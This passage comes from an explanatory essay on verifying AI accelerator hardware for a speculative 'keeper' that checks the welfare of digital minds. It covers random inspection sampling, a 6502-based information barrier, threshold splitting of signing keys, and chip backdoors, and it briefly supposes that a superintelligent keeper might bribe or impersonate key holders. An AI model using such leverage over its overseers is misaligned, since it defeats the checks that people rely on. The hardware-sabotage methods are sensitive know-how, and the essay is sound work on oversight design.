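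If the host doctors one of N copies, the inspector uses that copy with probability 1/N, in which case every copy she takes home is clean. The host therefore succeeds 10% of the time with ten copies and 1% of the time with 100. Taking more copies home doesn't reduce this risk, but it makes her more likely to find a doctored copy that she didn't choose for the measurement, which may deter the host from trying.

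Both sides must believe that the choice is random. NIST warns that undetected tampering with a random number generator can distort such a test, and it offers a public source of random numbers. Two parties who trust no public source can each choose a secret number and publish its hash. They then reveal and add the numbers, and the remainder after dividing the sum by N selects the copy. Neither side can steer the result after publishing its hash, as long as refusing to reveal a number counts as cheating.

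MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, caution that this only shifts the problem. The dismantled copy is evidence about the other only if neither has changed since the choice, and the other is in the host's building. Guards and seals may be enough for an inspection that lasts a few days, but a community would have its accelerators for decades.

Baker and colleagues describe a way for both sides to have custody at once. The inspecting side supplies, guards and operates a small cluster of computers. The inspected side controls the room around it, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much data goes out. For a welfare check, the keeper would own the checking computers, and the community would make sure that only verdicts left the room. The keeper wouldn't need an attestation from its own machines, but it would need staff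 in every community. The community would have to send its minds' states into a room full of the keeper's hardware, and the keeper would still have to confirm that those states were the real ones.

### A processor from before the dispute

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics themselves easier to trust by building an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, a 1970s design, has 4,237 transistors and runs at about a million cycles a second. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so an inspector can compare a suspect chip with a well-known original.

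The processor's age is also an advantage, because nobody designing it in the 1970s could have planned a trap for a warhead inspection system that didn't exist yet. It has so little computing power that there is little room to hide a complicated malicious program.

Yet it can do the job. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 bins and computes

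χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in bin i and Tᵢ is the template's count. A high total means that the object doesn't match. Kütt and Glaser tested the device 150 times on a cobalt source and 150 times on the same source with a little caesium added, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. At the radiation levels they expect in an inspection, a measurement would take two or three minutes.

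A processor this simple would be too slow to examine a mind. Even at one byte per cycle, it would take more than three years to read 100 terabytes. But it could control what information gets out by combining many pass-or-fail verdicts into a single indicator light. Ten thousand verdicts fit into 1,250 bytes. The keeper would still need a way to know that the verdicts were genuine.

In the far future, both sides would have to find chips made before either had a reason to rig them, and a very capable keeper might be able to forge an old chip. The simplicity of old chips is a more lasting advantage than their age. At one transistor per second, checking a 6502 would take about 70 minutes. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari, so checking it would take about 2,500 years, or three months if all 10,000 minds in the example shared the work.

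### Splitting the signing keys

The accelerators will be complicated chips, so somebody has to certify their keys and sign their firmware. A keeper that does this alone has all the powers described in the last section. If each community does it for itself, a community that breaks the welfare rules can certify a chip that doesn't exist and sign its own passes. The parties could instead split each signing key among n holders so that any k of them, but no fewer, can sign.

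Adi Shamir published the basic method in 1979. To split a key d under a three-of-five rule, choose random numbers a and b and define

f(x) = d + ax + bx²

Holder number i receives the share f(i). With d = 7, a = 2 and b = 1, the first three holders receive 10, 15 and 22, and they can recover the key d as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. Two holders together then learn nothing about d, because every possible key fits their two shares equally well.

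Reassembling the key would put it back in one place, where somebody could copy it. With newer methods, the holders use their shares to make partial signatures and combine those instead. They can also create the shares jointly, so that nobody ever has the whole key. Alternatively, each chip could store five ordinary public keys and accept firmware with valid signatures for any three of them. This takes a little more space but shows who approved an update.

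If each of the five holders is corrupt with independent probability 0.1, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

This compares with 0.1 for a single holder. But any three of the five holders could also block a repair by refusing to sign, just as they could approve a malicious update. Raising k, the number of signatures required, makes malicious updates harder to approve but repairs easier to block, and lowering it does the opposite.

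| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt holders can sign alone | Chance that corrupt holders can block a signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.08 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Blocking an update could do as much harm as signing a bad one. If three holders were communities that secretly used a flaw to forge passes, they would have a strong reason to block the fix, and the keeper couldn't rely on the check until the accelerators had that fix. If the accelerators also needed an approved update every three months, as in FlexHEG, three holders could shut down the whole community by withholding their approval.

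It may be better to remove some powers than to share them. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which the inspected side issues its own operating licences from a few known chips, and the inspector monitors those chips' messages. As the inspector, the keeper would see how many accelerators had a licence but couldn't withhold one. This would protect the minds from a keeper that wanted to switch them off, but the keeper would also lose its fastest way to stop a violation.

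### When the holders aren't independent

The figure of 0.009 assumes that the holders are corrupted independently. Suppose instead that with probability c something corrupts all five together, and that each holder's total chance of corruption stays at 0.1. The three-of-five rule then fails with probability 0.025 if c is 0.02, and 0.051 if c is 0.05. Adding holders can't reduce the risk below c.

All five might keep their shares in the same model of security device, so one flaw would expose them all, as happened with AMD's shared microcode key. A common interest could also compromise all five without any technical flaw. The communities might agree to certify a lenient welfare check if they all run cheap labour, or a harsh one if they all envy a rich neighbour.

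The choice of holders matters even without a conspiracy. Suppose the keeper, the inspected community and three outsiders each hold a share, and the keeper wants to sign firmware that leaks. The keeper will certainly sign and the community certainly won't, so the keeper needs two of the three outsiders. If each is corrupt with probability 0.1, it succeeds with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

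That is about three times the risk with five outsiders. It would be safer to let the keeper and the community watch every signing without giving either a share. A superintelligent keeper might still be able to persuade, bribe or impersonate several outsiders at once, in which case the independent probability of 0.1 would be a poor guide to the risk.

Corruption also builds up over time. If each holder has a 1% chance every year of losing its share to a thief, and nobody notices, there is about a 31% chance that thieves will have at least three of the five shares after 50 years. The holders can reduce this risk by adding a new random curve to the old one every year, chosen so that every share changes but the key stays the same. Thieves would then have to steal three shares in the same year, which lowers the risk over 50 years to about 0.05%. Changing the shares doesn't protect against a holder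 who has become dishonest.

### What shared control can't repair

Even honest holders can certify a bad chip. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to confidence in the security features of AI chips. They consider the first two to be problems of current or past products and the other four to be inherent. The last column lists what sharing control could add.

| Obstacle | What Baker and colleagues report | What shared control could change |
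|---|---|---|
| Mixed track records | Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' protections, though some products have improved | Little, except by rejecting products with a bad record |
| Poor security practices | Makers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their chips, and most AI chips have no separate region for security functions | Holders could refuse to certify a chip until outsiders had tested it |
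| Speed against security | Makers profit from faster chips and earlier releases | Holders could insist on slower, safer chips |
| Untrusted supply chains | The designer or the factory may work for the other side | Rival makers, open designs and examination of finished chips |
| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the network | Nothing without guards, cameras or seals |
| Flaws that nobody can patch | Owners may have to replace chips whose hardware is flawed | Holders could agree on a replacement, but somebody must pay for it |

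At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, replacing the example community's accelerators would cost $300 million.

Sharing could help most in supply chains. The keeper might require chips from three rival makers to examine each mind, and accept the majority verdict. If each maker's chip has an independent 0.1 probability of being compromised, the probability of a false verdict falls from 0.1 with one chip to 0.028 with three. But all three chips have to read the mind, so the probability that at least one leaks its contents rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The arrangement therefore benefits the keeper but leaves the community worse off.

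The three chips would have to examine copies of the mind's state, and the keeper would have to confirm that the copies were real. If each chip ran the mind itself, the community could support only about 3,300 minds.

Rival chipmakers may also be less independent than they look. Gloria Z thinks parties to a treaty probably couldn't accept relying only on chipmakers based in one country, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. AMD and NVIDIA both depend mainly on TSMC's factories. TEE.fail exploited the same weakness in Intel's and AMD's products, so competitors can make the same mistake.

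### From an open design to a finished chip

If everyone can read a chip's design, the parties need to trust its designer less. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners announced in 2019, publishes the design of a complete security chip. Caliptra, begun by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a smaller security block that makers can build into their own processors. Gloria Z notes that open designs have already reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. Ansari reports that the FlexHEG researchers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for their guarantee processor.

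Openness covers only the parts of a chip that its makers publish. An accelerator with Caliptra inside would still have billions of transistors whose design is secret, and attacks such as Fabricked got past AMD's security processor through the network outside it. A published design also does not prove that the factory followed it.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the general problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler turns readable source code into a program a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. It also detects when it is compiling the compiler's own source code, and inserts all of this malicious code into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the source, and the compromised compiler will still insert it into every new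 compiler it builds, even though people who read the source will find nothing wrong.

David A. Wheeler later developed a test for software. Take the compiler's source code s and an unrelated compiler T. Compile s with T, then use the result to compile s again:

C₁ = T(s), C₂ = C₁(s)

If the suspected compiler was honestly built from s, it should match C₂ exactly. The test requires reproducible builds, and it works unless T contains the same trap.

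Chip designers depend on similar tools, which turn a readable description of a circuit into a layout of transistors and wires. Two parties could run different tools and compare how the resulting circuits behave. But a factory then makes the chip from the layout, and nobody can compare the finished chip with the layout file byte by byte.

A factory can sabotage a chip with changes small enough to pass ordinary tests. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors. The wiring looked the same and the circuit passed its built-in tests, but numbers that should have had 128 unpredictable bits could have as few as 32. If an enclave made its keys with such a generator, and testing each guess took 10,000 operations, a single accelerator could try all the possibilities in less than a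 twentieth of a second. In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues built a backdoor from as little as one extra logic gate, which ordinary testing would almost never trigger. It gathers a small electric charge each time an attacker's program repeats an unusual operation, and when the charge is high enough, the program gains control of the processor.

An examiner can look for such changes by stripping a chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues tried this on four chips of different generations, after altering the design files in 40 places so that they no longer matched the chips. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, whose 28-nanometre technology was already old by the standards of AI accelerators. The 6502's features are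 almost 300 times as wide, and Kütt and Glaser hope to examine them with X-rays without destroying the chip.

Comparing the pictures with a large design is still hard. Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scanned layout matches the source description among the open research problems. The pictures also show only circuits and may not reveal what the factory stored in rewritable memory, so the holders would have to check the firmware separately.

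Because the examination destroys the chip, it can cover only a sample. Suppose the community orders 10,100 accelerators and dismantles 100 chosen at random. If the factory altered every chip in the same way, one good examination is enough, provided the method can detect the alteration. If it can't, examining the other 99 won't help. If the factory altered just one chip, the community has only a 1% chance of picking it. With 300 altered chips, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 95%, assuming the examiner recognises the alteration. As with inspections of seals, sampling can expose widespread tampering but can't protect a mind running on a rare altered chip.

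### Keys that nobody put there

A factory that builds the chip correctly can still keep a copy of the secret it writes into the fuses, and splitting the root key does not protect against such copies. Each chip can instead make a secret key from its own physical variation. When certain memory cells receive power, tiny differences between their transistors make each cell settle at 0 or 1. The chip turns this pattern into a key, much as the sealed case described earlier makes one from its mesh.

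Gloria Z names this as the exception to the rule that hardware keys require trust in whoever made them. With it, the factory doesn't need to write a key, but somebody still has to read out each chip's public key and certify it. Otherwise the keeper can't tell which keys belong to real chips, because a program pretending to be a chip can produce a public key too. A dishonest factory could also install a circuit that only imitates random variation and calculates the key from the chip's serial number and a secret formula. The keys would look random to everyone else, and finding the imitation would require the same microscope as finding any other trap.

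The community is also a threat here. In 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues read the start-up pattern of one chip's memory and altered a second chip to reproduce it. An owner with the right equipment could copy an accelerator's identity the same way.

Joint certification would deal with part of this. Each accelerator would be started for the first time in front of the holders and would create its key there, and three of the five holders would have to sign the public half of that key. They would choose a random sample of the chips to be dismantled and seal the rest in their cases. At ten minutes each, certifying all 10,000 accelerators would take almost 1,700 hours, and the holders would have to meet again for every replacement.
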